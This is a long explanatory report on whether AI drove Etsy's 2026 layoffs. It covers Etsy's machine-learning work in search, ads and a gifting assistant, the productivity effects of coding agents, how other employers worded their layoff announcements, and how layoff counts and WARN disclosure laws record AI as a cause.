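Etsy's marketplace had more than 100 million items for sale at the end of 2025, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the SEC. A search for a ceramic mug can match far more listings than anyone will look at, so software ranks them. In April 2026 Etsy told shareholders that its search had often favoured popular items over those that best suited the individual buyer. The company was moving to models that learn from each shopper's past and current behaviour.

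PYMNTS reported that by August Etsy had profiles of more than 65 million buyers, which it used in search results, the app's home screen and marketing messages. Each profile contained three times as many signals as earlier in the year, according to CX Dive (2026). A signal might be a click, a purchase or a saved item. With good profiles, a buyer of plain wooden furniture and a collector of 1970s glass can see different results when they search for "lamp".

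The software also has to identify what each item is, but sellers often bury the important details among postage times and care instructions. Pat Geitner of Etsy described one solution in a May post on the company's engineering blog, *Code as Craft* (2026). Etsy trains a language model to write short summaries of listings that shoppers never see but that help its search and recommendation software.

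The training starts with a real search, such as "sculptural stoneware pottery", a listing the shopper clicked, saved or bought, and another the shopper did not choose. The language model writes several summaries of each listing, and Etsy's existing search model scores how closely each summary matches the search. The reward grows with the gap between the chosen listing's score and the other's, and training makes the language model more likely to write summaries that increase it. Stuffing every summary with popular keywords doesn't help, because it raises both scores. Over many rounds, the model learns to describe what makes an item distinctive instead of repeating its title.

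Another Etsy model judges whether a listing fits a search. It did 8.7% better on a standard accuracy measure when given these summaries instead of keywords from sellers' descriptions. Etsy had not yet tried the summaries in live search. People still had to choose the training data, design the reward and measure the results, and a specialist in Etsy's goods checked the summaries against the listings. Geitner thanked eight colleagues, including members of two machine learning teams.

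Advertising takes similar work. When a shopper searches, Etsy predicts how likely they are to click on each advertisement and how likely a click is to lead to a purchase. Purchases are rare, so the model has few examples to learn from. Engineers therefore also trained it to predict when shoppers would put an item in their basket, which happens more often and is a good sign that they mean to buy. Training it on favourites too made it worse, because people mark many things as favourites without intending to buy them. Amanda Steigman of Etsy reported on the blog in March that, in tests, the new model did 3.5% better on a standard measure of predicting purchases.

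Small improvements like this are worth a lot to a company of Etsy's size. Its take rate rose by 1.3 percentage points in the year to the second quarter. PYMNTS reported that finance chief Baker attributed about 0.8 points of that to the sale of Reverb and the rest to advertising, where machine learning was making ads more relevant and pacing sellers' budgets better. Half a percentage point of a quarter's $2.6 billion in GMS is about $13 million, or $52 million a year, which is almost as much as the $55 million the layoffs would save on the earlier estimate. Machine learning may not account for all of that gain, since sellers could also have bought more advertising for other reasons, but Etsy still had a strong financial reason to want more people who can do this work.

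The gifting assistant, which Etsy was still testing in August, needs a different kind of engineering. After a shopper describes the recipient and the budget, a language model chooses whether to search the listings, look at an item or retrieve what it has stored about the recipient. It uses each result to choose the next step until it can suggest a shortlist. ZenML's *Conversational AI Gifting Assistant for E-commerce Search* (2026), a summary of a talk by Etsy engineer Derrick Kondo, describes some of the faults his team fixed. The model sometimes ran searches repeatedly, so the engineers added software that tells it to sum up after five repeats and stops it after ten. It also gave listing numbers that did not exist, so the software now checks them against a record of what the searches found.

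In May, Etsy also launched a trial version of an app inside ChatGPT that lets people search for and compare its goods, according to Retail Dive. AI assistants bring in less than 1% of Etsy's traffic, though these visitors are more likely to buy, and they spend more per order. Etsy needs some engineers to connect its listings to such services, but the app is too small to explain much of the 12% cut.

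These products explain why Etsy wanted more machine learning expertise, but not why it wanted fewer people overall. It could have added specialists and kept everyone else, or retrained some of its existing engineers. Kondo's team had already built a tool to help product engineers with little machine learning experience test AI agents, so Etsy did not think only specialists could do this work.

### AI in the engineers' own work

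It is much harder to find out how much Etsy's engineers rely on AI to write code. The business section of Etsy's annual report covers machine learning in search and advertising, and AI tools for sellers, but not coding tools. Geitner and Steigman wrote about models that serve shoppers. None of these documents gives the share of Etsy's code that AI writes or the time it saves.

Before the August cuts, Rafe Colburn, Etsy's chief product and technology officer, spoke about AI and jobs in a panel discussion that the software company DX published as *AI and engineering productivity*. He described a job as a bundle of tasks and said AI was "a clean substitute for some of those tasks". But he expected software to become cheaper to build and demand for it to keep rising. He did not think there were likely to be fewer engineers in the near future, and said, "I bet against it." He was also looking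 forward to a new class of interns that summer.

Colburn expected Etsy's engineers to use AI tools. He had not made them compulsory, because he thought their adoption was "completely inevitable", but he said that a job applicant who refused to use them would struggle to reach the next round. He also said that Etsy was producing more code and that automated code reviews were helping. So AI was already part of the work in engineering, the group that later lost the most people.

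Before Etsy had a layoff to explain, its head of engineering bet that there would not be fewer engineers. The timing makes this useful evidence that he didn't see AI as a reason to shrink his group. But he was speaking about the industry as well as Etsy, to an audience of people who work with engineers, and he may have changed his mind by August.

Etsy came closest to reporting a gain in speed in its April letter to shareholders. It wrote that it could now build and improve AI features, such as its new assistants for buyers and sellers, "in weeks rather than months", and credited "advances in modeling capabilities". This could mean that coding tools had made its engineers faster, or that a ready-made language model can now do things for which Etsy would once have had to train its own. The claim covers only AI features, so it doesn't show that all of Etsy's engineering had sped up.

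About three senior engineers and one designer took Etsy's gifting assistant from first development to a limited release in six weeks. According to ZenML, the team attributed this speed to LangChain, a set of ready-made software parts for building AI agents, and not to AI coding tools. Engineers from Etsy's technical platform also worked directly with the product team, much like the mixed teams that the restructuring plan was meant to create. The project therefore supports Etsy's argument about organisation at least as well as it supports the idea that AI reduces the number of engineers a company needs.

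### How much do coding agents speed up a software team?

A coding agent is an AI program that takes an instruction, changes the code, runs tests and tries again if something fails. By 2026 some companies were using these agents for much of their routine work. Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) reports that an AI tool handled 65% of the product engineering code changes on one team at Anthropic, which makes the tool. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the company's engineers used AI coding tools every week, and that 94% said the tools made them more productive.

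These figures show that use is widespread, but not how much more a team gets done. An agent can make 65% of the changes without the team finishing 65% more work, and people can feel more productive without their company releasing features any sooner. Anthropic also sells these tools, and Spotify's figures come from a talk at an Anthropic event.

Results at MongoDB, a database company, were less encouraging. Its head of developer productivity described the company's 18 months of work with AI on a podcast by Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. One finding, according to the episode notes, was that "AI saved coding time but had zero impact on velocity", which usually means the rate at which teams finish work. But the notes also say that AI does help when senior engineers use agents. The strongest agents are recent, and Spotify's use of the tools took off only after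 Anthropic released a better model in late 2025.

AI can save coding time without speeding up the team because engineers spend most of their week on other things. On the DX panel, Collin Green of Google cited a figure from a Microsoft colleague that developers spend only about 14% of their time writing code, or 5.6 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI halved that coding time, an engineer would do the same work in 37.2 hours, a gain in output of about 7.5%. If AI eliminated it, the gain would be about 16%.

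That is not a firm limit, because agents also help with testing, reviewing code and finding faults. But someone still has to decide what to build, get other departments to agree and check that it works. Brian Houck of Microsoft told the same panel that some features there took two years or more from planning to release, and he blamed planning and setting priorities more than code review. So it is reasonable to assume a gain of around 15% for a team that uses coding agents well, though some teams will gain much more and others almost nothing.

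### When higher productivity costs jobs

Suppose a company has 800 engineers and AI raises the output of each by 15%. (These are illustrative numbers, not Etsy's.) To produce the same amount as before, it needs 800 divided by 1.15, or about 696 engineers, which is 13% fewer. But the company may want to produce more:

| Output the company wants | Engineers needed | Change from 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 696 | −104 |
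| 5% more | 730 | −70 |
| 15% more | 800 | 0 |
| 25% more | 870 | +70 |

The technology is the same in every row, but the number of jobs depends on what the company does with the extra capacity. AI can therefore make a layoff possible without being the reason a manager would give for it. If the company in the top row stops at 696 engineers, its chief executive could honestly say the decision was about focus, even though the same cut would have reduced output without the tools.

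Etsy told shareholders it wanted to do more and spoke of "accelerating initiatives", Home News Now reported. That suggests one of the lower rows, where higher productivity doesn't reduce jobs. But more code isn't always worth paying for. Etsy tests changes on a fraction of its users, and with a limited number of shoppers it can run only so many reliable tests at once, so at some point another engineer adds less to sales than the job costs.

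The size of the cut would fit the example. Etsy went from about 1,820 people to 1,600, so each remaining employee would have to produce about 14% more to keep output the same. However, better coordination could produce that gain as well as AI could, and Etsy may also have accepted doing less of some work.

AI can also make poor coordination a bigger problem. Suppose a change to Etsy's app takes five weeks of work and five weeks of waiting between departments. If AI halves the work, the total falls from ten weeks to seven and a half, two-thirds of it waiting. Removing the handoffs then becomes the best way to save more time. On the DX panel, Colburn made a similar point about code review, in which a colleague has to approve each change. He said that waiting for approval is annoying after two days of writing code, but feels much worse when the writing took ten minutes.

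AI tools could have made silos and handoffs a more urgent problem by speeding up work. That would connect AI to the restructuring without contradicting Etsy's stated reason for it, but Etsy has not confirmed this.

### Evidence from the cuts themselves

The layoffs roughly fit the suspicion that AI was behind them. Most of the cuts fell on Product and Engineering, where AI coding tools are most useful. They came about three months after Etsy told shareholders that it could build AI features in weeks. At the same time, both Patel Goyal and Baker said that Etsy would strengthen its machine learning skills.

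If, as Etsy says, the problem was slow handoffs between designers, product managers and engineers, a reorganisation to fix it would also fall mainly on Product and Engineering. The choice of department is therefore weak evidence of the cause. A list of the roles cut would be much more useful, but Etsy has not published one.

Etsy made cuts aimed at management years before coding agents existed. When it cut 22% of its staff in 2017, it said it wanted to streamline middle management and senior levels, according to *Etsy Is Reorganizing Its Workforce, Which Includes More Layoffs* (King, 2017). Many of the jobs were in product management, marketing and administration. If Etsy cut mostly the same kinds of jobs in 2026, there would be little need to explain the layoffs by AI.

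Etsy had also begun working on coordination before it merged its product and technology posts in September 2025. Etsy says it reorganised its product and marketing departments in early 2025 to work more closely together. This was well before the late-2025 surge in coding agents that Spotify described, so those agents can't have been the original reason for the effort. They could still have influenced how many people Etsy decided it needed in August 2026.

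Neither the Form 8-K nor the widely quoted parts of the memo identify a task that Etsy had handed over to AI. The company has at least tested AI on work that its staff might otherwise do. Value Added Resource's *Etsy Explores How To Turn LLMs Into Specific AI Answer Engines* describes an experiment in which language models answered questions using material from employees and the seller forum. The test measured only whether the models could answer accurately, and it has no clear connection to jobs in Product and Engineering. The lack of a documented example supports Etsy's statement a little, but companies rarely publish which tasks they have automated, and Etsy had just denied that AI drove the layoffs.

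### Which meaning of "driven by AI" fits best?

Of the four meanings, skills change has the most support. Machine learning was increasing Etsy's advertising income, and the company was rebuilding its search and recommendations around machine learning. This probably influenced which people Etsy kept. But we don't know how many of the 220 lost their jobs for this reason, and it could be a small minority.

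There is no good evidence that AI took over anyone's whole job. Colburn spoke of AI replacing tasks, and he expected the jobs to remain. It is more plausible that AI let teams do the same work with fewer people, as in the earlier example of the checkout team that needs ten engineers instead of twelve. Etsy's engineers were using AI tools, and a productivity gain of 10% or 15% would be enough to make some jobs unnecessary. It is not known whether Etsy had achieved such a gain by August and chose to use it to employ fewer people.

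It seems unlikely that Etsy cut jobs to pay for AI. Baker had said that Etsy was offsetting its higher AI spending elsewhere, and some of the AI it describes is fairly cheap. Etsy uses a small, freely available model to write its listing summaries, and its new advertising model costs less to run than the one it replaced. The gifting assistant's team did worry about the rising price of using language models, but the assistant was still in limited release. None of this suggests AI costs large enough to require 220 job cuts.

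Etsy may also have cut jobs because it expected AI would soon let it manage with fewer people. This is hard to test because it depends on what executives expected. Colburn thought that AI coding tools were inevitable and that software would become cheaper to build, and a chief executive who agreed could reasonably plan for a smaller engineering group. But Colburn drew the opposite conclusion, and Etsy said it would keep hiring in product and engineering. It is therefore possible that Etsy cut jobs in anticipation of AI, but less likely than that it wanted different skills.

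## Why do some employers deny AI's role while others advertise it?

Etsy said that AI was changing its work without replacing its staff, and Microsoft and Patreon had said nearly the same in July 2026. Coinbase, by contrast, had given AI as a reason for its job cuts in May. Investors, staff, customers and recruits want to hear different things about AI, so what an employer says depends partly on whose reaction worries it most. A denial like Patel Goyal's is therefore weaker evidence about AI's role in the layoffs, though it may still be true.

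### Earlier boasts about saving labour

Executives used to advertise their progress with AI by the number of workers it could replace, according to Axios, which cites the payments company Klarna and the business software company Salesforce as examples. Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling as much customer service work as 700 full-time agents could. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later boasted that Klarna could do "much more with less". In 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI had helped reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads".

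Klarna's claim was about capacity. An assistant can do the work of 700 people without 700 people losing their jobs, for instance if customer queries are growing. Benioff went further by describing a department that had shrunk by about 44% and naming AI as a cause, though some of those people may have moved to other posts. According to a headline on the news site Salesforce Ben, Salesforce has since cut more roles, including some in Agentforce, its own AI agent business. Its job cuts have therefore gone beyond support work that AI could take over.

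Both claims were about customer support, where a company can count the conversations that software handles and work out how many people it would otherwise need. Product engineering has no similar unit of work to count, so a company like Etsy would find it harder to make a claim as exact as Klarna's, even if it wanted to.

### Coinbase and Upwork

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 14% of its staff on 5 May 2026, or just under 700 people according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (2026). Chief executive Brian Armstrong published his email to employees, which Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026) reproduces. He attributed the cuts to the need to lower costs in a down crypto market and to AI changing how Coinbase's employees worked. He wrote that engineers were using AI to finish work in days that once took a team weeks,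 and that non-technical staff were now releasing code.

Armstrong also explained how AI would change the organisation. Coinbase would have at most five layers below its top two executives, and some leaders would have 15 or more people reporting to them. Every manager would have to do hands-on work. The company would try "one person teams", in which a single employee does the engineering, design and product management with help from AI agents.

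Etsy also wanted fewer handoffs and flatter teams, but Patel Goyal did not say that AI made them possible. Two companies can announce much the same reorganisation, with one crediting AI and the other denying that AI drove it. Coinbase may have relied more on AI than Etsy did, but Armstrong gave no measure of the productivity gain and did not say how many of the job cuts were due to AI rather than the weak market.

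Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, announced on 7 May that it would cut about 24% of its workforce. In its Form 8-K, the company said the plan would build "a more efficient operating model" and prepare it for profitable growth "as the nature of work evolves". It did not name AI in that explanation. But according to Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), management said demand had slowed from late February because of economic uncertainty and because customers were adopting AI faster, which reduced lower-value freelance work.

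AI can lead to layoffs even if it does none of the work of the people laid off. If a shop owner uses a chatbot to write product descriptions and stops hiring a freelancer through Upwork, the company loses its fee, and with enough lost fees it can no longer afford some of its own staff. Etsy's marketplace was growing in August 2026, so it had no comparable loss of demand to explain. Upwork also openly called its plan a cost reduction programme and expected it to lower yearly costs by about $70 million, according to index.vn's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

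Upwork had its own reasons to be careful about AI, since it makes money when people hire other people. Seven months before the cuts, chief executive Hayden Brown told Brady (2025), in *Upwork CEO Hayden Brown*, that there would be "plenty of work for humans". Upwork's AI-related projects were still growing in early 2026, so the layoffs do not refute that claim. But a company can need fewer employees even if it is right about the demand for human work in general.

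Other companies credited AI while denying that they wanted to save money. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, wrote in *Building for the future* that its cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise". It said they were about how a fast-growing company operates "in the agentic AI era", when AI agents carry out whole tasks. The Next Web reported that the property website Zillow presented 500 job cuts as a way to become faster and more "AI-native" rather than to save money. Etsy also denied cutting jobs to save money, but it said AI was not the driver either, leaving speed and focus as its only explanation.

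### Microsoft and Patreon

Microsoft announced on 6 July that it was eliminating about 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in its commercial business and its Xbox games division. Amy Coleman, its head of human resources, told staff that these roles were "not being replaced by AI". In the same memo, published as *The latest in our company transformation*, she wrote that AI was changing how work gets done and could now automate some everyday tasks.

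Her denial was only about roles, and she conceded a point about tasks. Like Patel Goyal's memo, that leaves open the possibility that a team needs fewer people even though AI has taken over nobody's whole role. Coleman's explanation is more plausible for some of the cuts than for others. Microsoft was restructuring Xbox and handing four game studios to new management, which can lead to job cuts whether or not anyone there uses AI.

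Patreon, a platform where fans pay artists, writers and podcasters for their work, laid off 93 people, a fifth of its staff, on 23 July. In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Patreon Lays Off 20 Percent of Its Workforce*, Patreon's chief executive, Jack Conte, wrote that the company was not making the changes "because we believe AI replaces humans". But he added that AI had transformed how the company worked and built products, and that this affected "how we operate and organize".

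Conte connected AI to Patreon's organisation more openly than Patel Goyal did to Etsy's. His denial concerned a belief about people in general, so he could be sincere and still think that Patreon could manage with 20% fewer employees because each employee got more done.

### What a company gains by crediting AI

Investors want evidence that spending on AI is paying off, and a smaller payroll is easy to understand. Suppose a company cuts 10% of its staff. If it says sales have fallen, investors conclude that it has fewer customers to serve. If it says AI now lets 90 people do the work of 100, investors can hope for the same sales at a lower cost for years to come. A company with falling sales therefore has a reason to attribute its layoffs to AI.

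Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) describes companies as increasingly blaming AI for job cuts that have a mix of causes, including ordinary cost cutting and market pressure. Coinbase is one of its examples, but it is not a clear case of concealment, because Armstrong listed the weak crypto market first in his email.

Companies that sell AI have a further reason to credit it. Salesforce sells AI agents to other businesses, so when Benioff said it needed fewer support staff, he was also telling potential customers what they might save. This does not explain every case, because Microsoft also sells AI but denied that AI was replacing workers. Microsoft's shares had fallen nearly 23% in the first half of 2026, according to CTech (2026), so proof that AI was saving labour would have been useful at the time.

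In *Microsoft Cut 4,800 Jobs While Spending $190B on AI*, Ellison (2026) contrasts the denial with Microsoft's $190 billion in AI spending and reports that analysts think job cuts help fund AI investment. At an assumed $250,000 a year per person, cutting 4,800 roles would save $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the $190 billion. Executives under pressure over large AI spending may still look for savings wherever they can. Coleman's statement does not rule out this motive, because cutting payroll to fund AI is different from replacing people with it.

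### What it risks

An employer that wants its staff to use AI tools has a practical reason to say that the tools are not there to replace them. The employees who stay, about 98% of the workforce at Microsoft and about 88% at Etsy, also read the layoff memo. If they believe that AI took their colleagues' jobs, they have less reason to help their employer adopt it. An engineer who can now finish a week's work in three days may not tell anyone if she expects the company to respond by cutting her team.

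Attributing layoffs to AI may also put off recruits. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced layoffs, told Axios that a reputation for "working hard to replace employees with software" can taint a company. The effect depends on whom the company wants to hire. Armstrong said Coinbase would concentrate on people who could manage "fleets of agents", and some of them may prefer an employer that talks about AI this way.

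Worry about AI's effect on jobs had become widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, the group that includes most new graduates, from 61% to 73%.

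A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,287 US adults found that 61% thought AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. The poll ran from 12 to 14 August and had a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Poll* (2026). Six in ten respondents also rated the national economy as bad, so their pessimism about opportunities may have had causes other than AI.

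Etsy could not have seen either result when it wrote its memo, because CBS and YouGov ran their poll a week later and Pew published its findings on 18 August. But in a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans already thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025.

The timing only loosely supports the idea that executives changed their tone because public opinion changed. Most Americans already expected AI to reduce jobs in 2024, the year of Klarna's boast, and Armstrong credited AI about five weeks after Quinnipiac published its poll. The surveys also covered what people expected from AI, but not whether they would leave an employer or stop buying from a company that replaced staff with it. They show why a communications department might worry, but they don't measure how much a company would lose.

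Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which only 27% of US adults said they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. A company's denial that AI drove its layoffs may not reassure many of the others, but employers could issue one anyway because silence might look worse.

### Etsy's interest in human work

Etsy had more reason than most technology companies to avoid appearing to replace people with AI. It sells handmade goods under the slogan "keeping commerce human", and AI-generated listings had already driven away sellers and reduced buyers' trust. A headline about Etsy replacing its own staff with AI would have given both groups more to complain about. Patreon was in a similar position. Conte wrote that its strategy depended on the value of human creativity, and in the month of the layoffs the company announced a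 way to stop AI companies from collecting its creators' work.

On the earlier estimate, the layoffs would save Etsy $55 million a year. Etsy keeps about 72 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs, so a revenue drop of about $76 million, or a little under 3%, would cancel out those savings. There is no evidence that a different memo would have reduced Etsy's sales by that much. Shoppers who dislike AI-generated art may not care whether AI wrote the code for the checkout page. But executives' fear of losing sales can be enough to influence what they write.

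Etsy could also please investors with its progress on AI without connecting AI to the layoffs. It told them about better search results, more relevant advertisements and the gifting assistant, all of which are supposed to raise sales, while telling staff that AI had not driven the cuts. Coinbase was in a weaker market and had more reason to explain its layoffs in a way that made a smaller company seem better.

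Advisers told Axios that companies should not turn layoffs into "an AI victory lap" and should give every audience the same reason, since messages to staff leak and employees follow earnings calls. Etsy followed the first piece of advice closely but the second only partly, because its earnings call put much more weight on machine learning than the memo did.

### Is "speed and focus" a cover story?

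The Next Web called the language of speed and focus "standard cover" for layoffs at profitable technology firms. Two weeks earlier, in *Patreon cut 20% of its staff* (2026), it had described Conte's position on AI as "the same careful non-answer" that other companies were giving. The criticism is partly that such language commits a company to very little. Almost any company would like to be faster and more focused, so one that wanted to cut costs or replace staff with AI could give that reason as easily as one that really did make decisions too slowly.

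Layoff memos evidently follow a common pattern, whether the companies copied one another or took similar advice. Conte wrote that AI could not substitute for his colleagues' "creativity, judgment, detail orientation, or craftsmanship". Thirteen days later, Patel Goyal praised her staff's creativity, judgment and expertise. She also used the heading "Why now", as Armstrong had in May. All three companies offered at least 16 weeks of severance pay, though Coinbase specified that minimum for its US employees.

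Companies' explanations can follow a common pattern and still be true. Companies in the same industry often have the same problems, and if AI is changing the skills they all need before it replaces many people, they will describe it in similar terms. A convenient explanation can also be true. Etsy benefited from blaming silos and handoffs, but it had begun working on them long before the layoffs.

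The criticism is more convincing about the number of job cuts, which Etsy's wish to move faster does not explain well. A company can give a true reason for cutting jobs and leave out another reason for how many it cut.

### AI washing and its opposite

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. A company that hired too many people during a boom might do it to avoid admitting the mistake. Companies can also do the opposite and play down AI's role. A company that needs fewer engineers because of coding agents might lay some off and say publicly that it is simplifying its structure. This practice has no settled name, and outsiders find it harder to spot because an employer that credits a simpler structure avoids questions about which AI tools it uses and what they do.

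Executives' plans for AI can go well beyond what their company does. Meta wanted to cut teams by 60% because of AI, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, but it laid off about 10% of its staff in May. A similar internal plan at Etsy would be strong evidence against Patel Goyal's denial. Without one, people have to decide how much to believe a denial from a company that had good reasons to issue it.

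A simple calculation shows how an incentive affects that judgement. Imagine 100 companies that lay people off. AI is the main cause at 40 of them, and something else is at the other 60. Assume that all 60 truthfully deny that AI drove the cuts. How much a denial is worth then depends on how many of the 40 also deny it:

| Pressure to deny AI's role | False denials | True denials | Share of denials that are true |
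|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 60 | 94% |
| Moderate | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| Strong | 40 | 60 | 60% |

Before hearing from any of the companies, an outsider would have put the chance that AI was not the main cause of a company's layoffs at 60%. If companies are under little pressure to deny AI's role, a denial raises that chance to 94%. If the pressure is so strong that every company issues a denial, the chance stays at 60%, because honest and dishonest companies say the same thing. Even then, the denial is not evidence that AI was the main cause, because it does not lower the chance below 60%.

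Etsy probably fell between the employers with reason to deny AI's role and those with reason to advertise it. Its brand was built on human work and it had staff to reassure, which gave it reason to deny that AI drove the layoffs. But other companies had openly credited AI that year and Etsy could have done the same, so its denial deserves a little weight.

Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more trust. Armstrong had no obvious reason to draw attention to a weak crypto market, and Upwork had none to tell investors that AI was reducing demand for some of the work it sells, so both admissions are fairly credible. Patel Goyal's remark that AI was changing the skills Etsy needed is a less clear case, because it was unwelcome news for employees who lacked those skills but may have pleased investors.

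## How could an outsider tell whether AI caused a layoff?

AI caused a layoff if the company would have kept the job had AI not existed. Nobody can observe Etsy in a world without AI, so an outsider has to rely on the reasons employers announce, the notices they file with the government, surveys, or comparisons between jobs that AI can and can't do. This evidence can give a rough idea of AI's effect on the US labour market, but it is much less useful for explaining why one company cut 220 jobs.

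### Counting the reasons employers give

Many news reports about AI and layoffs rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm tracks layoffs through public statements and government filings and sorts them by industry, state and reason, according to a 2025 brief from the trade publication HR Dive. It has treated AI as a separate reason since 2023.

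Employers cited AI more than any other reason for job cuts for the fifth month in a row, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), which came out the day after Etsy announced its layoffs. They had cited AI for 112,713 cuts so far that year, about 24% of the total.

The firm also explained how it labelled two of July's cuts. Visa attributed a 7% reduction to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and the firm counted those jobs under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 utilisation review nurses, who check whether treatment is medically necessary. It had adopted software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Because the hospital had not made clear which product it used, the firm put the 12 jobs under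 "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

If the union is right, the nurses lost their jobs to AI in the most ordinary sense, but the AI total leaves them out. It includes Visa's job cuts, although Visa spoke of reshaping work and did not have to show that AI had taken over anyone's tasks. The firm consistently goes by what the employer says, and Montefiore, unlike Visa, did not name AI.

The count also doesn't record mixed causes. The reasons listed in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) add up to exactly 529,914, the total number of cuts announced that year, so each cut is counted under only one reason. If a company cuts 100 jobs partly because of weak sales and partly because of AI, the count can't include both reasons for the same job.

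The monthly figures for layoffs attributed to AI rise and fall sharply. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, put the November figure at more than 16 times October's. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, lists the figure for May.

| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
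| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| October | about 1,250 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

AI tools did not get worse between May and October, so the 97% fall must have come from changes in which companies announced layoffs and how they explained them. A few large employers can change the total substantially. If the firm counted all of Visa's roughly 2,600 jobs, those jobs made up nearly a quarter of July's AI figure. Without them, AI would have led that month's list by only about 400 jobs.

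November's rise came partly from new kinds of employer. Andy Challenger told Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods maker, said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Challenger's firm records the full announced figure even when a company spreads the cuts over several years, so some of the jobs in a month's count may still exist years later.

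By the end of November, employers had attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI for the year, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Part of this growth reflects a change in what employers are willing to say. In the first half of 2025, they explicitly attributed only 75 cuts to AI, out of about 20,000 they attributed to technology of any kind, HR Dive reported. In the first half of 2026, they attributed nearly 102,000 to AI and about 1,400 to automation. Cuts attributed to AI therefore rose more than a thousandfold, while the total for all technology rose about fivefold, a large but much more plausible increase.

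Etsy's denial keeps its 220 job cuts out of the count of AI-related cuts, whether or not the denial is true. The firm's August report did not say how it had classified Etsy's cuts, but the most likely label is restructuring, the largest category that month with 16,173 cuts. If Patel Goyal had written that AI drove the decision, the same 220 people would have left, but August's AI figure would have been 6% higher. Because the label depends on what she said, the count can't be used to check whether her statement is true.

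Larger companies' wording affects the count more. Microsoft cut 4,800 roles in July while denying that AI was replacing them, a number equal to 44% of the cuts attributed to AI that month. In the July report, Andy Challenger said he expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as governments start to regulate, which will make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

### Layoff notices

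Employers also have to notify the government before some large layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice, and New York requires 90 days' notice, as Smolyn explains in *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments*. In 2025 New York began requiring employers to disclose in these notices whether AI contributed to the layoff. Officials could then, in principle, compare a company's public explanation with what it told the state.

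Giella reported in December 2026 that no employer had cited AI in a New York notice since the change, so there is nothing to compare yet. Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted 31,935 announced job cuts in New York by the end of August. If AI had accounted for 22% of them, as it did nationally, that would be about 7,000 cuts. Many of those would have been part of layoffs too small or too scattered to require a notice, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

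Giella's two explanations are that AI isn't driving layoffs or that employers aren't reporting it accurately. The second seems more likely, at least for some employers, given how many companies were publicly crediting AI. But an employer could also answer no in good faith. The state has not settled what counts as a yes, and Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company that says AI is "reshaping" its work also has not necessarily said that AI caused a particular layoff.

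Etsy is based in Brooklyn, so New York's rules are the obvious ones to check, but it probably did not have to file there. Whether a company must give notice depends on how many people it lays off at one site, not across the whole company:

| Law | Layoff that requires notice | Could Etsy's 220 job cuts reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | 500 people at one site, or at least 50 who make up a third of its staff | Only through the one-third rule |
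| New York | 250 people at one site, or at least 25 who make up a third of its staff | Only through the one-third rule |
| California | 50 people within 30 days at a site that has had 75 or more staff | Yes, if 50 of them worked at one California site |

Etsy cut 12% of its workforce, so a site would have had to lose staff at nearly three times that rate to reach one-third. If 150 of the 220 people laid off worked from Brooklyn, New York's rule would apply only if that office had no more than 450 staff, including remote workers attached to it. This is possible for a company of 1,820, especially since most of the cuts were in one group, but Etsy has not published a breakdown by site.

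Etsy's timetable also suggests that it did not expect to give 90 days' notice to most of the people leaving. It announced the plan on 5 August and expected to substantially complete it by 30 September, 56 days later. A 90-day notice given on 5 August would have run until 3 November. The timetable isn't conclusive, because a company may regard a cut as complete once it has notified the employee.

A WARN notice would have added little evidence about whether AI caused the layoffs, because Etsy's managers would have filled it in and would have had no reason to contradict what the chief executive had just told the staff. It could still have provided other details, since these notices usually give the number and location of the jobs and sometimes list job titles.

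### New reporting laws

Other states are following New York. A Connecticut law requires employers to disclose in WARN notices whether a layoff is connected to AI or other technological change. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in June 2026, and it took effect in October. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September. It requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California employers have until July 2027 to prepare, and the state will then publish a summary every quarter.

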